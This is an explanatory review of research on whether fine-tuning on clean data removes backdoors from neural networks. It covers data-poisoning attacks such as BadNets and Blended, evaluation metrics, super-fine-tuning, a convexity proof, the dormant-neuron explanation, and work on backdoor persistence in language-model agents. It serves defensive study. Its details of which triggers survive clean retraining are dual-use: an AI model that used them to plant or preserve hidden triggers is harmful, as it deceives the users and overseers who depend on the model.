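# Does fine-tuning remove backdoors from neural networks?

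## Backdoors, fine-tuning and how removal is measured

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that changes the network's output whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. On all other inputs the network behaves as its user expects. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually for less time than the original training. People fine-tune downloaded networks to fit them to their own tasks, so it would be convenient if fine-tuning on clean data (correctly labelled examples without the trigger) also removed any backdoor. Researchers have published evidence both that it does and that it does not. Most of their experiments use image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

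The worry goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which described two ways a user can end up with a tampered network. The user can pay an outside company to train a network or download a trained one from a public repository. Either way, the user receives millions of weights, the numbers learned in training, and cannot tell by looking at them what rules they encode.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

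Suppose an image classifier has ten classes, one of which is class B. An attacker picks some training images from the other nine classes, puts a small white square in the corner of each, and changes their labels to B. The attacker then returns them to the training set, and training proceeds as usual.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network's predictions move further from the labels. On a poisoned dataset, this loss is the sum of one part for the clean images and one for the poisoned images (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*). Training treats both parts alike. A network with a small total loss will recognise dogs and ships as usual and will also output B for anything with a white square in the corner. The square is easy to learn because it looks the same in every poisoned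 image and always goes with the same label.

A few poisoned images can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 to a face-recognition training set of roughly 600,000 images. The resulting network classified more than 90% of inputs with the trigger as the attacker's chosen identity.

The obvious check is to validate the network by running it on labelled images held back from training and counting the correct answers. None of those images has the square, so none triggers the backdoor. On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that their backdoored networks had error rates on clean images at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's, and some had lower rates. The same networks gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of digits with the trigger.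 A larger validation set would not have helped, because it would only have added more images without the trigger.

Four attacks on image classifiers come up again and again in the fine-tuning experiments:

- BadNets, named after the 2017 paper, stamps the same visible patch on every poisoned image.
- Blended, which Chen and colleagues introduced, mixes a faint overlay into the picture, like a weak double exposure.
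- SSBA, from Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, gives each image its own trigger, a pattern of noise too faint to see.
- The label-consistent attack, from Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays true.

The label-consistent attack requires distorting the images as well as adding a patch, because a network can otherwise learn to classify a correctly labelled bird by its feathers without relying on the patch. When Turner and colleagues only stamped patches on correctly labelled images, the attack mostly failed, even with a quarter of the target class's images poisoned. It worked once they also distorted the images slightly, which made the birds harder to recognise and left the patch as the easiest feature to learn.

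### The two parts of a classifier

A network can be split into a feature extractor, φ, and a classifier, w. The feature extractor is everything before the last layer or layers, and it turns an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), called features. The classifier turns the features into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. When the classifier is a single linear layer, it has one column of weights for each class, and the scores are wᵀφ(x): each class's score is the sum of the features multiplied by the matching weights in its column. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin et al., 2023) uses this notation. Some experiments put two or three layers on top of φ, in which case the formula describes only the final step.

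A backdoor aimed at class B works only if adding the trigger changes φ(x) and the changed features score highest on the column for B. If either condition fails, the triggered image (an ordinary image with the trigger added) is no longer classified as B.

Gradient descent, the procedure behind nearly all training, works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the step. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, one image with true class y changes the column for class c by an amount proportional to

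(1[c = y] − p_c) φ(x),

where p_c is the probability the network currently gives to class c, and 1[c = y] equals 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. So every change to w is built out of the features of the images in the fine-tuning set. And the changes shrink towards nothing as the network becomes both correct and confident on those images.

The change in φ is harder to write down. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, solved a simplified case in which the feature extractor is also linear, φ(x) = Mx for a matrix M. Their paper is about accuracy on unfamiliar data rather than backdoors, but the algebra applies. Each training image x changes M by a multiple of wxᵀ, so M changes only along directions that the training images contain. Suppose the trigger brightens a corner that is black in every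 clean image. Fine-tuning on clean images then leaves M's response to that corner unchanged, however long it runs, and only a change in w can stop that response from contributing to class B.

Real feature extractors are not linear. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so fine-tuning on clean images also changes its response to a trigger patch in the corner. But because clean images don't contain the trigger, they don't directly train the network to ignore it, and any loss of the backdoor is a side effect.

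### Three kinds of fine-tuning

Classifier-only fine-tuning freezes the feature extractor φ and trains only the classifier w. When w is a single linear layer, this is called linear probing. A triggered image keeps the same features it had after the attack, so training can change only how w maps those features to classes.

Whole-model fine-tuning trains φ and w together, starting from the weights the user received.

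The remaining method is to re-initialise the classifier by replacing w with random numbers, then train the whole network. This discards the attacker's column for B before training starts. It also makes the network's predictions bad again, so the loss is high and the early updates are large. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of defences, describes the step in the same terms. Min and colleagues also tried freezing the new random w and training only φ, so that all of the adjustment has to happen in the features.

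Papers use "fine-tuning" to mean training different parts of a model. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) use "conventional fine-tuning" to mean training the whole model. They point out that attacks on downloaded encoders had normally assumed a user who trains only the classifier. Two papers can therefore seem to contradict each other about fine-tuning when their experiments trained different weights.

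The amount of clean data also varies. Sha and colleagues gave the defender the full training set in their main experiments. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) allowed 5% of it in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences. Learning rates differ too. Min and colleagues used rates of 0.01 to 0.03 for the whole model but 0.3 to 0.7 for the classifier alone.

### What the numbers mean

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and implant the backdoor. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so a rate of 0.5% means 250 poisoned images. Min and colleagues tested rates from 0.5% to 20%, and Wu and colleagues from 0.1% to 10%. The label-consistent attack cannot go above 10% on CIFAR-10 because it poisons only images from the attacker's target class, which make up a tenth of the training set.

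Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network gets right. A defence has to preserve it, since destroying the network's ability to classify images would also remove the backdoor.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. Turner and colleagues measure it only on test images from outside the target class. Some others include target-class images, which count as successes even when the model is just classifying them correctly. On a ten-class task, including them makes a considerable difference when the rate is low.

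A network with no backdoor can have an "attack success rate" of 10% if the test includes images that already belong to the target class, B. For example, a clean network with 94% accuracy might be tested on 10,000 images, 1,000 from each class, all with a trigger that has no effect on it. It puts 940 of the true B images in class B. It gets 540 of the other 9,000 wrong, and if those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 60 of them land in B. That makes 1,000 images out of 10,000, or 10%. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) leaves out the true B images and tests on the 9,000 from the other classes, which would give the same network a rate of 60 out of 9,000, or 0.7%.

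With ten classes, random guessing gives a result near 10% whether or not the test includes the target class. But if an accurate network gets 10% on a test without the target class, that is about fifteen times the clean level, and some of the backdoor may remain.

The safest comparison is with a clean network shown the same triggered images. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, reported that baseline beside every main result:

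| Task | Classes | Success rate, no backdoor | Success rate, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (photographs) | 10 | 10.38% | 99.73% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 12.30% | 98.51% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 1.67% to 2.79% | 95.04% to 98.64% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 37.53% to 46.11% | 97.64% to 99.14% |

The house-number dataset is unusual because its classes are unequal in size and the attacker's target, the digit one, is the most common. A defence that reduced the attack's success rate to 40% there might have removed the whole backdoor, while the same rate on STL10 would mean that a large part of it still worked. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also uses a clean network for comparison. It runs the clean and backdoored networks on identical triggered samples and takes the difference as the effect of the backdoor.

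A low success rate can also hide errors. If fine-tuning leaves a network that sends triggered images to class C instead of B, the success rate drops to zero while every answer is still wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that get their true class. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), which tests its method on text, compares the treated model's accuracy on triggered inputs with that of a model retrained without the backdoor. It uses the gap as its main measure of whether the trigger's effect has shifted to another label.

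An untargeted backdoor only has to make the network wrong, so researchers measure how much accuracy the network loses on triggered inputs, rather than how often it outputs a target class. Gu and colleagues trained a three-class sign detector to give a random wrong label to any sign with a yellow square on it. Its accuracy on these signs was 1.3%. Guessing would give about 33%, so the network must still have been recognising the signs to avoid the right answer. The clean detector scored 82.0% on the same signs and 90.0% on signs without the square.

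That last drop, of eight points, is the sticker's effect on a network with no backdoor, so only the drop beyond it can be attributed to the attack. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of baseline. One of its untargeted backdoors made a network misclassify 93.16% of triggered satellite images, compared with 26.68% for the clean network.

### Where fine-tuning meets a backdoor

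Sha and colleagues separate three situations, and the same procedure can give different results in each.

A user may download an encoder, which is a feature extractor without a classifier, and train a classifier on top of it, either freezing the encoder or training it as well. The attacker controls the encoder φ but not the classifier w, so the whole backdoor has to be in the features. Jia and colleagues did this by making the encoder give triggered images almost the same features as a picture from the target class. Any classifier that labels that picture correctly will then tend to put the triggered images in the same class.

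A user may instead download a complete classifier and transfer it to a new task. The new task has different classes, so the user must replace the old w with a newly initialised one. Gu and colleagues tested this by transferring a backdoored network from American to Swedish traffic signs. The attacker's target class may not exist in the new task, which makes the ordinary success rate hard to apply. Sha and colleagues count the attack as successful if the network still assigns triggered images to a single class, whichever class that is.

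The user may instead keep the network on its original task, with the same classes and the same w, and fine-tune it only to remove a suspected backdoor. Sha and colleagues call this the most difficult situation for a defender, and the update formula for w suggests why. The clean images are the same kind the network was trained on, often the same images, and it already classifies nearly all of them correctly and confidently. The term (1[c = y] − p_c) is then close to zero for every class, so the weights hardly move at an ordinary learning rate.

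## The case that fine-tuning on clean data removes backdoors

People who think fine-tuning removes backdoors attribute its failures to learning rates that were too low, or to training only the classifier. A defender can use a higher learning rate than usual.

Their argument is that large steps disturb everything the network has learned, including the backdoor. Errors on clean images then raise the loss, so further training corrects them. The fine-tuning set has no triggered images, so errors on those don't affect the loss, and the damaged backdoor stays damaged. On this view, the defender only has to disturb the weights enough to damage the backdoor, then restore accuracy by training on clean data.

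Sha and colleagues argued at length in December 2022 that fine-tuning on clean data removes backdoors. They tested three situations and fine-tuned the whole model in each. In the easiest, which used a downloaded encoder, one pass through the fine-tuning data cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.8% to 12.7%.

### Moving a backdoored network to a new task

For the transfer experiments, Sha and colleagues trained backdoored networks on CIFAR-100 (50,000 small photographs in 100 classes), with 10% of the images poisoned. They used five attacks, namely BadNets, Blended, WaNet (which bends the image slightly), Input-aware (which generates a different trigger for each image) and LF (which adds a smooth pattern that leaves the image's frequency spectrum looking normal). They then replaced the last layer and trained the whole network on clean images from CIFAR-10 or from GTSRB, the traffic-sign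 dataset.

On CIFAR-10, one epoch of plain fine-tuning cut the success rate of BadNets from 94.5% to 37.8%. The rate was around 20% after 20 epochs and 22.1% after 100. It would be 10% if triggered images were spread evenly over the ten classes, so fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor but achieved almost nothing in the last 80 epochs. Fine-tuning also worked against most of the other attacks.

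Fine-tuning on a new task helps the defender in two ways that fine-tuning on the original task does not. The new last layer starts with random weights, which causes large early updates. The features also have to change, because features that separate 100 classes are not ideal for separating ten other classes.

### A learning rate that rises and falls

Sha and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning on the original task failed to remove a Blended backdoor from a CIFAR-10 network. They fine-tuned the whole network on the full clean training set for 100 epochs, and the attack still succeeded on 97.8% of triggered images.

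They then varied the learning rate. At 0.0001 the backdoors survived 100 epochs, at 0.001 they faded gradually, and at 0.1 they disappeared within a single epoch. The high rate also lowered clean accuracy. Since high rates removed the backdoor and low rates preserved accuracy, Sha and colleagues alternated between them, in a procedure they call super-fine-tuning:

1. Start at a base rate of 0.0003.
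2. Raise the rate in a straight line to a peak of 0.1, then bring it back to the base.
3. Repeat this cycle for about ten epochs.
4. Keep cycling for the remaining epochs, but with a peak of only 0.001.

At the first peak in the learning rate, each step is more than 300 times as large as the same gradient would produce at the base rate. Steps this large move the weights away from values that fit the clean data, so the loss rises and the gradients grow. The low-rate part of each cycle then restores accuracy. The second phase, which has a much lower peak, is meant to reduce overfitting.

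Super-fine-tuning cut the success rate of the Blended attack on CIFAR-10 from 99.8% to 8.1% and left clean accuracy at 93.7%, taking about five minutes on one graphics processor. In the transfer experiment, it cut the success rate of BadNets to 9.6% within three epochs. Sha and colleagues also tested six established defences, and super-fine-tuning generally gave the lowest success rates and the highest clean accuracy. The only other method that removed Blended on CIFAR-10 was Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it. On CIFAR-100, Neural Cleanse needed almost seven times as much computing as super-fine-tuning.

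Whether 8.1% means that the whole backdoor has gone depends on the baseline. Sha and colleagues considered it in line with clean images. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, an audit of how researchers score backdoor defences, give a stricter comparison. Using the same toolkit, they found that a network that had never seen the Blended trigger put only 2% to 3% of triggered images in the target class. The treated network was probably still a little more responsive to the trigger than a clean one. Even so, an attack that had worked almost every time now failed more than nine times in ten. (An attacker who could train the treated network again would, however, find the backdoor quicker to put back than to plant in a clean network.)

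### How much clean data this takes

Super-fine-tuning still worked with only 20% of the clean training set, reducing the Blended attack's success rate to 4.4%. With 10%, or 5,000 images, it failed, and the attack's success rate was still 95.4%.

A defender with little data can compensate by raising the peak learning rate further. On CIFAR-100, with 10% of the data, raising the peak from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the Blended attack's success rate from 98.8% to 0.4%. But on CIFAR-10, the same change lowered the Blended network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. Sha and colleagues recommend a peak of 0.1 for defenders with plenty of data and a higher one for those without.

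It isn't clear why the method fails so abruptly between 20% and 10%. Fewer images also mean fewer steps per epoch, so the network may have trained too briefly at the high learning rate. If so, more epochs might have helped as much as more data.

More clean data also makes a defence less damaging to a network's accuracy. Xu and colleagues measured this for fine-pruning, which switches off the parts of a network that are least active on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest. They applied it to networks with no backdoor, so any loss of accuracy came from the defence itself. The networks lost 3.79 percentage points of accuracy when fine-pruning used 1% of the clean data, and 0.28 points when it used all of it.

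### A proof for convex losses

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* that, for a certain class of loss functions, enough fine-tuning on clean data always removes the backdoor.

Let θ stand for all the weights of a model. Let L_b(θ) be its average loss on clean data, and L_p(θ) its average loss on triggered images that carry the attacker's label. If a share α of the training data is poisoned, the attacker's training finds the weights θ_mix that minimise

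α L_p(θ) + (1 − α) L_b(θ).

Training without a backdoor would have found θ*, the weights that minimise L_b alone. According to the theorem, fine-tuning on clean data can bring the model from θ_mix as close to θ* as the defender likes.

The proof assumes that both losses are strongly convex. Roughly, each loss is shaped like a bowl and curves upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction. This minimum curvature is σ_b for the clean loss and σ_p for the poisoned loss. A bowl has only one lowest point, so θ* is unique.

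The first step limits how far the attacker can have moved the model:

‖θ_mix − θ*‖ ≤ α ‖∇L_p(θ*)‖ / (α σ_p + (1 − α) σ_b).

The left side is the distance between the poisoned and the honest weights. The clean loss has zero slope at θ*, so only the poisoned images push the weights away from it. The numerator is the strength of that push, which equals the slope of the poisoned loss at θ* times the share of poisoned data. The denominator is the least curvature that the combined loss can have. The greater the curvature, the less a given push can move the minimum.

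The second step starts at θ_mix and runs gradient descent on clean data, with a learning rate of 1/(σ_b t) at step t. According to the theorem, the weights come within a distance ε of θ* after

α γ_p / (ε (α σ_p + (1 − α) σ_b))

steps, where γ_p is a constant that limits how steep the poisoned loss can be. The formula grows with α, so a more heavily poisoned model takes longer to clean. The learning rate starts high and then falls, and Li and colleagues conclude that a large initial rate speeds up removal. Sha and colleagues had found much the same by experiment.

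The step count should be treated with caution because the proof assumes that the poisoned model starts far enough from θ*. If it starts closer, the bound is determined by the randomness of the training steps and no longer depends on α. The proof also relies on a standard lemma about the squared distance, but the paper applies it to the distance itself. When the lemma is applied correctly, the number of steps grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so the model still reaches θ*, but more slowly.

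The larger problem is that deep networks don't have strongly convex losses. A strongly convex loss has a single lowest point, so a backdoored model must have a higher clean loss than the model without the backdoor, and that difference drives fine-tuning towards θ*. A deep network has many settings of its weights that fit the clean data about equally well, and some of them contain a backdoor. Fine-tuning that starts from a backdoored setting can stay there, because the clean loss is already about as low as it can get.

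The assumption can fail even for a linear model. If the trigger is in a corner that is black in every clean image, the weights on that corner have no effect on the clean loss, so σ_b is zero. Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every weight towards zero, restores some curvature and would eventually erase those weights, but slowly. At the settings Li and colleagues used in their experiments (a decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.01), each step shrinks such a weight by about five parts in a million, or around ten times that with momentum.

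So the theorem shows that clean training will undo a backdoor if the backdoor makes the network worse on clean data and the weights don't get stuck during training. This doesn't prove that fine-tuning removes backdoors from real networks.

### Networks that keep changing

Li and colleagues then tested deep networks, where the proof doesn't apply, focusing on models that their owners update regularly as the world changes. They trained a small image classifier on half of MNIST (handwritten digits) or half of CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images poisoned, and fine-tuned it 15 times for five epochs each. Before each update, they rotated the digits by another four degrees or shifted the colours of the photographs a little further. Without updates, these changes would have lowered accuracy from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs.

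In tests of BadNets, Blended and WaNet, all three backdoors faded as the updates went on. A backdoor's lifespan was the number of updates before its success rate fell below 50%. Backdoors from the original training usually lasted longer than ones the attacker added during a later update. More conspicuous triggers lasted longer than faint ones, and WaNet, the least visible of the three, faded soonest. Larger changes in the data made all three fade faster.

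One result contradicts the theorem. Raising the poisoning rate made the backdoor last longer at first, as the formula predicts, but beyond a certain point it made the backdoor disappear sooner. This happened with every attack on both datasets. Li and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

The learning rate mattered much more than the length of training. Increasing training from five epochs per update to 20 made little difference. Raising the rate from 0.005 to 0.5 removed every backdoor at the first update, but after 15 updates accuracy had fallen to 60% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on MNIST. A rate that rose steadily from 0 to 0.5 and fell back to 0 within each update also removed the backdoor within one update in most cases, while accuracy held at 91% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on MNIST. This remedy is nearly the same as the one another research group found.

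"Failed to outlast one update" is a weaker result than it sounds, because a network that still gave the attacker's label to 40% of triggered images would fall below the 50% cut-off and count as having lost its backdoor. The changing data also helped remove the backdoors, much as a new task does, by giving the network something to learn at every update. A defender who wants to clean a network without changing its task doesn't have that advantage.

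### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In more recent experiments, fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoors planted by some attacks but not by others. These experiments also confirm that the learning rate strongly affects the result.

The best evidence that fine-tuning removes backdoors comes from Xu and colleagues, who repeated the standard BackdoorBench test of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The test trains the whole network for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, on the usual 5% of the clean data. They trained eleven networks with the BadNets backdoor, and fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate to 5% or less in all of them, and to 1.5% on average. On networks without a backdoor, the same treatment lowered accuracy by only 0.13 points.

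WaNet backdoors were almost as easy to remove. Xu and colleagues tried fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes a network while keeping its internal activity close to that of an already fine-tuned copy. In networks where the WaNet attack had worked, these three methods removed the backdoor in 21 of 24 attempts. When Xu and colleagues lowered the learning rate during the original training, as is usual, the methods succeeded in all 33 attempts.

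The same three methods failed in 68 of 69 attempts to remove backdoors planted by four other attacks: Blended, LF, Refool (which adds a fake reflection, as if the camera were behind glass) and FTrojanNN (which hides its trigger in the image's frequencies). Xu and colleagues made these attempts on 23 networks.

The BackdoorBench result rules out the broad claim that ordinary fine-tuning on a small clean set is enough to remove backdoors. It doesn't refute Sha and colleagues, whose method also failed against Blended when they had only 10% of the data and a peak learning rate of 0.1. The BackdoorBench test used 5% of the data and a learning rate of 0.01.

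The split between attacks also appears on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, fine-tuned ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on 1% of the clean data:

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.1% | 0.7% | 76.5% | 52.5% |
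| WaNet | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.2% | 68.1% |
| Blended | 99.9% | 99.9% | 76.0% | 68.4% |
| Refool | 97.7% | 92.3% | 75.7% | 66.8% |

Fine-tuning again removed the BadNets and WaNet backdoors and left the other two nearly intact. But every network lost at least seven points of accuracy, and the BadNets network lost 24. These losses are large enough that few people would want to use the repaired networks.

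Xu and colleagues also tested the learning rate directly. They trained 14 new BadNets networks with their own code and fine-tuned each for ten epochs on 5% of the clean data:

| Learning rate | Average success rate left | Networks cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.6% | 0 of 14 |
| 0.02 | 61.3% | 1 of 14 |
| 0.05 | 1.8% | 14 of 14 |

Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.05 lowered the accuracy of a never-backdoored network by about 4.4 points. A fivefold change in the learning rate took fine-tuning from complete failure to complete success, so a report that "fine-tuning failed" is of little use without the rate.

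The same trade-off exists outside image classification. *When the World Lies* (2026) tested a backdoor in a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. The researchers fine-tuned each model, used it to train a new controller, and measured the controller's score. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the backdoored model's controller scored 952 without the trigger and 17 with it. At 0.003, it scored 648 and 670, so the trigger no longer had any harmful effect. But the higher rate badly damaged a clean world model, whose controller scored 156, compared with 957 at the lower rate. With less fine-tuning data, the higher rate reduced the backdoored model's scores to between 50 and 60 with or without the trigger, so the gap closed only because the controller had stopped working.

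How well fine-tuning works can also depend on how the attacker trained the network, which the defender usually can't see. Xu and colleagues found that standard BackdoorBench fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 1.5% in BackdoorBench's BadNets networks but 36.9% in their own, although the trigger, architecture and amount of clean data were the same. BackdoorBench had trained its networks for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, while Xu and colleagues had trained theirs for 40 epochs at 0.1. When they copied the BackdoorBench recipe, fine-tuning left only 2.0%. When they copied its learning rate but kept to 40 epochs, fine-tuning left 13.2% and removed the backdoor from one network out of three. They don't name a cause, and with three networks per recipe they couldn't have isolated one. Still, a good result on one laboratory's BadNets networks doesn't guarantee a good result on another's.

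Most of the evidence also comes from small images. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that more than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, compared with about 20% on ImageNet. In the review's own experiments, neural attention distillation was among the best methods on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet it badly damaged clean accuracy in every type of network tested. The review didn't test plain fine-tuning, but the accuracy losses that Lee and colleagues measured on ImageNet suggest a similar problem.

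There is less evidence for models trained on images paired with captions, such as CLIP. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, report that an attacker can backdoor CLIP almost perfectly by poisoning 0.01% of its training data. They propose finding the poisoned examples in the dataset, which doesn't help someone who has already downloaded the model. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a survey, describes CleanCLIP, a two-stage defence designed for these models. Neither defence is plain fine-tuning, so their success wouldn't show that fine-tuning alone removes backdoors from CLIP.

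## The case that fine-tuning on clean data leaves backdoors in place

Standard fine-tuning failed against almost every Blended, LF, Refool and FTrojanNN backdoor. People who doubt fine-tuning think such failures have a general cause: clean images never directly train a network to ignore a trigger. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) gives the best-known version of this argument. It proposes that a backdoor uses neurons that are dormant on clean images, with outputs at or near zero, and that training on clean images therefore leaves these neurons unchanged.

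### Neurons that clean images don't use

Many image classifiers are built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias. It outputs the total if that is positive and zero if it isn't:

a = max(0, u·x + b).

Here x is the list of inputs from the previous layer, u is the neuron's weights and b is its bias. Suppose a neuron responds to an attacker's white square and connects to the score for class B through an outgoing weight v, so it adds v times its output to that score. The square contributes 5 to u·x, clean images contribute nothing, and b is −3. On a clean image, u·x + b is −3 and the neuron outputs 0. On a triggered image, u·x + b is 2 and the neuron outputs 2. If v is 10, the neuron then adds 20 to the score for class B, which could easily outweigh everything else in the image.

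Now fine-tune on a clean image. Let g be the rate at which the loss changes with class B's score. The gradients are

∂L/∂v = g a,

∂L/∂u = g v x if u·x + b is positive, and 0 otherwise.

Both are zero because a is zero and the total is negative, and the gradient for b is zero for the same reason. Gradient descent on clean images therefore leaves this neuron exactly as the attacker made it, however long training runs. A higher learning rate doesn't help directly, because the gradient it multiplies is zero.

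The argument holds strictly only if the neuron's inputs stay the same. Fine-tuning the whole network also changes the earlier layers, so the square might contribute 2 instead of 5, and the neuron would stop firing. Clean images might also begin to push the total above zero. The neuron would then add to the score for class B on pictures of dogs and ships, the loss would rise, and training would correct it. A nearly dormant neuron is also less protected than a fully dormant one, because if it fires on even a few clean images, the gradient for u contains the factor v, which is large in a strong backdoor.

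Gu and colleagues had noticed that triggered images activate neurons that have low output on clean ones, and Liu and colleagues found the same in networks for recognising faces and speech. Liu and colleagues then measured each neuron's average output on clean inputs in the last convolutional layer, and pruned (switched off) the neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest. At first nothing changed, because the pruned neurons were active on neither clean nor triggered inputs. Once they had pruned 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, the attack's success rate fell sharply while clean accuracy stayed close to its original level. Further pruning also lowered clean accuracy.

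A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the attack's success rate has fallen, so Liu and colleagues also tried stopping when clean accuracy had dropped by about 4%. At that point, the attack's success rate was 0% on faces, 13% on speech and 35% on traffic signs.

### The effect of one clean step

The single neuron is a special case of a calculation that applies to any model. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use it to estimate what one step of clean training does to the backdoor loss, L_p. This is the same L_p as in the proof for convex losses, and a low value means a strong backdoor. If θ is the weights before the step and θ′ the weights after it, then

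L_p(θ′) ≈ L_p(θ) − η G_bd · G_cl,

where η is the learning rate, G_cl is the gradient of the clean loss and G_bd is the gradient of the backdoor loss. The formula follows from the definition of a gradient. A clean step moves the weights by −η G_cl, and a small move changes the backdoor loss by G_bd times that move. The product G_bd · G_cl multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results, so it measures how far they overlap.

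- If the product is positive, a step that lowers the clean loss also lowers the backdoor loss, and fine-tuning strengthens the backdoor.
- If it is zero, the step has no effect on the backdoor, at least to a first approximation.
- If it is negative, the step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor.

A dormant neuron adds nothing to the product of G_bd and G_cl, because its weights have zero gradient in G_cl, although they contribute to G_bd. But the product covers every weight in the network, and a triggered image also passes through many weights that clean images use. These shared weights can make the total positive or negative.

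The product is also close to zero when G_cl is small everywhere, which happens when the network already classifies clean images correctly and confidently. A backdoor could then survive fine-tuning even if no neurons are dormant.

There is a reason to expect zero or negative values from a network trained on poisoned data in the ordinary way. If a share α of that data is poisoned and training has reached a minimum of the combined loss, the two gradients must cancel, so α G_bd + (1 − α) G_cl = 0. Each gradient then points directly against the other, unless both are zero. So a backdoor that makes the network worse on clean data starts to fade at once, as in the convex case, while one that doesn't is under very little pressure. (This assumes that the fine-tuning images give much the same gradient as the clean images in the original training set.)

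Zhan and colleagues measured a scaled version of the product in three backdoored language models before fine-tuning. The scaled product was negative in all three, and clean fine-tuning did weaken all three backdoors.

The formula is reliable only for a small step. Both gradients change as the weights move, so the sign at the start doesn't determine what happens over thousands of steps. Zhan and colleagues saw success rates go up and down during fine-tuning. The formula also leaves out the curvature of the loss, which matters most when steps are large, as in super-fine-tuning. If the backdoor starts out very strong, its loss can rise a long way before the model stops giving the attacker's output and the success rate falls. Zhan and colleagues therefore treat the backdoor's initial strength as a separate factor.

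### Three networks from 2018

Liu and colleagues tested fine-tuning on three backdoored networks. A face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as the same chosen person. A spoken-digit recogniser output the next digit up when it heard a certain noise pattern. A traffic-sign detector misclassified any sign with a Post-it note on it.

They also made a second version of each backdoor, designed to evade pruning, in which triggered and clean inputs had to use the same neurons. This version tests the dormant-neuron explanation. Because clean inputs activate the backdoor's neurons, fine-tuning ought to change them, and the backdoor should be easier to remove.

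| Network | Backdoor | Success before | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ordinary | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Faces | shared neurons | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Speech | ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | shared neurons | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | shared neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

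Fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary face backdoor, weakened the speech backdoor and barely affected the traffic-sign backdoor. Fine-pruning, which prunes the network before fine-tuning it, worked much better against the speech and traffic-sign backdoors and never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues define the success of the untargeted traffic-sign backdoor as the share of the detector's clean accuracy that is lost on signs with the note. The clean detector that Gu and colleagues tested would score about 9% by that formula, so the backdoor may not account for all of the remaining 28.8% success rate.

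These results only partially support the dormant-neuron explanation. Pruning had shown that the face backdoor depended on neurons that were dormant on clean faces, yet fine-tuning alone removed it completely. In the speech network, the shared-neuron backdoor survived fine-tuning better than the ordinary one, contrary to the explanation's prediction. Only the traffic-sign network matched the prediction. Liu and colleagues conclude that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should choose the ordinary backdoor, but that would have been the worse choice for the speech network. They report one network for each combination, so some of these differences could be due to chance variation between training runs.

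Recent work on speech also suggests that dormant neurons are not the full explanation. *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that plain fine-tuning kept clean accuracy high but did not lower attack success rates. It identifies backdoor neurons and "hybrid" neurons, which serve both the backdoor and clean inputs. Adding a term based on the size of the gradient to fine-tuning reduced the number of both.

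### Small gradients and large weights

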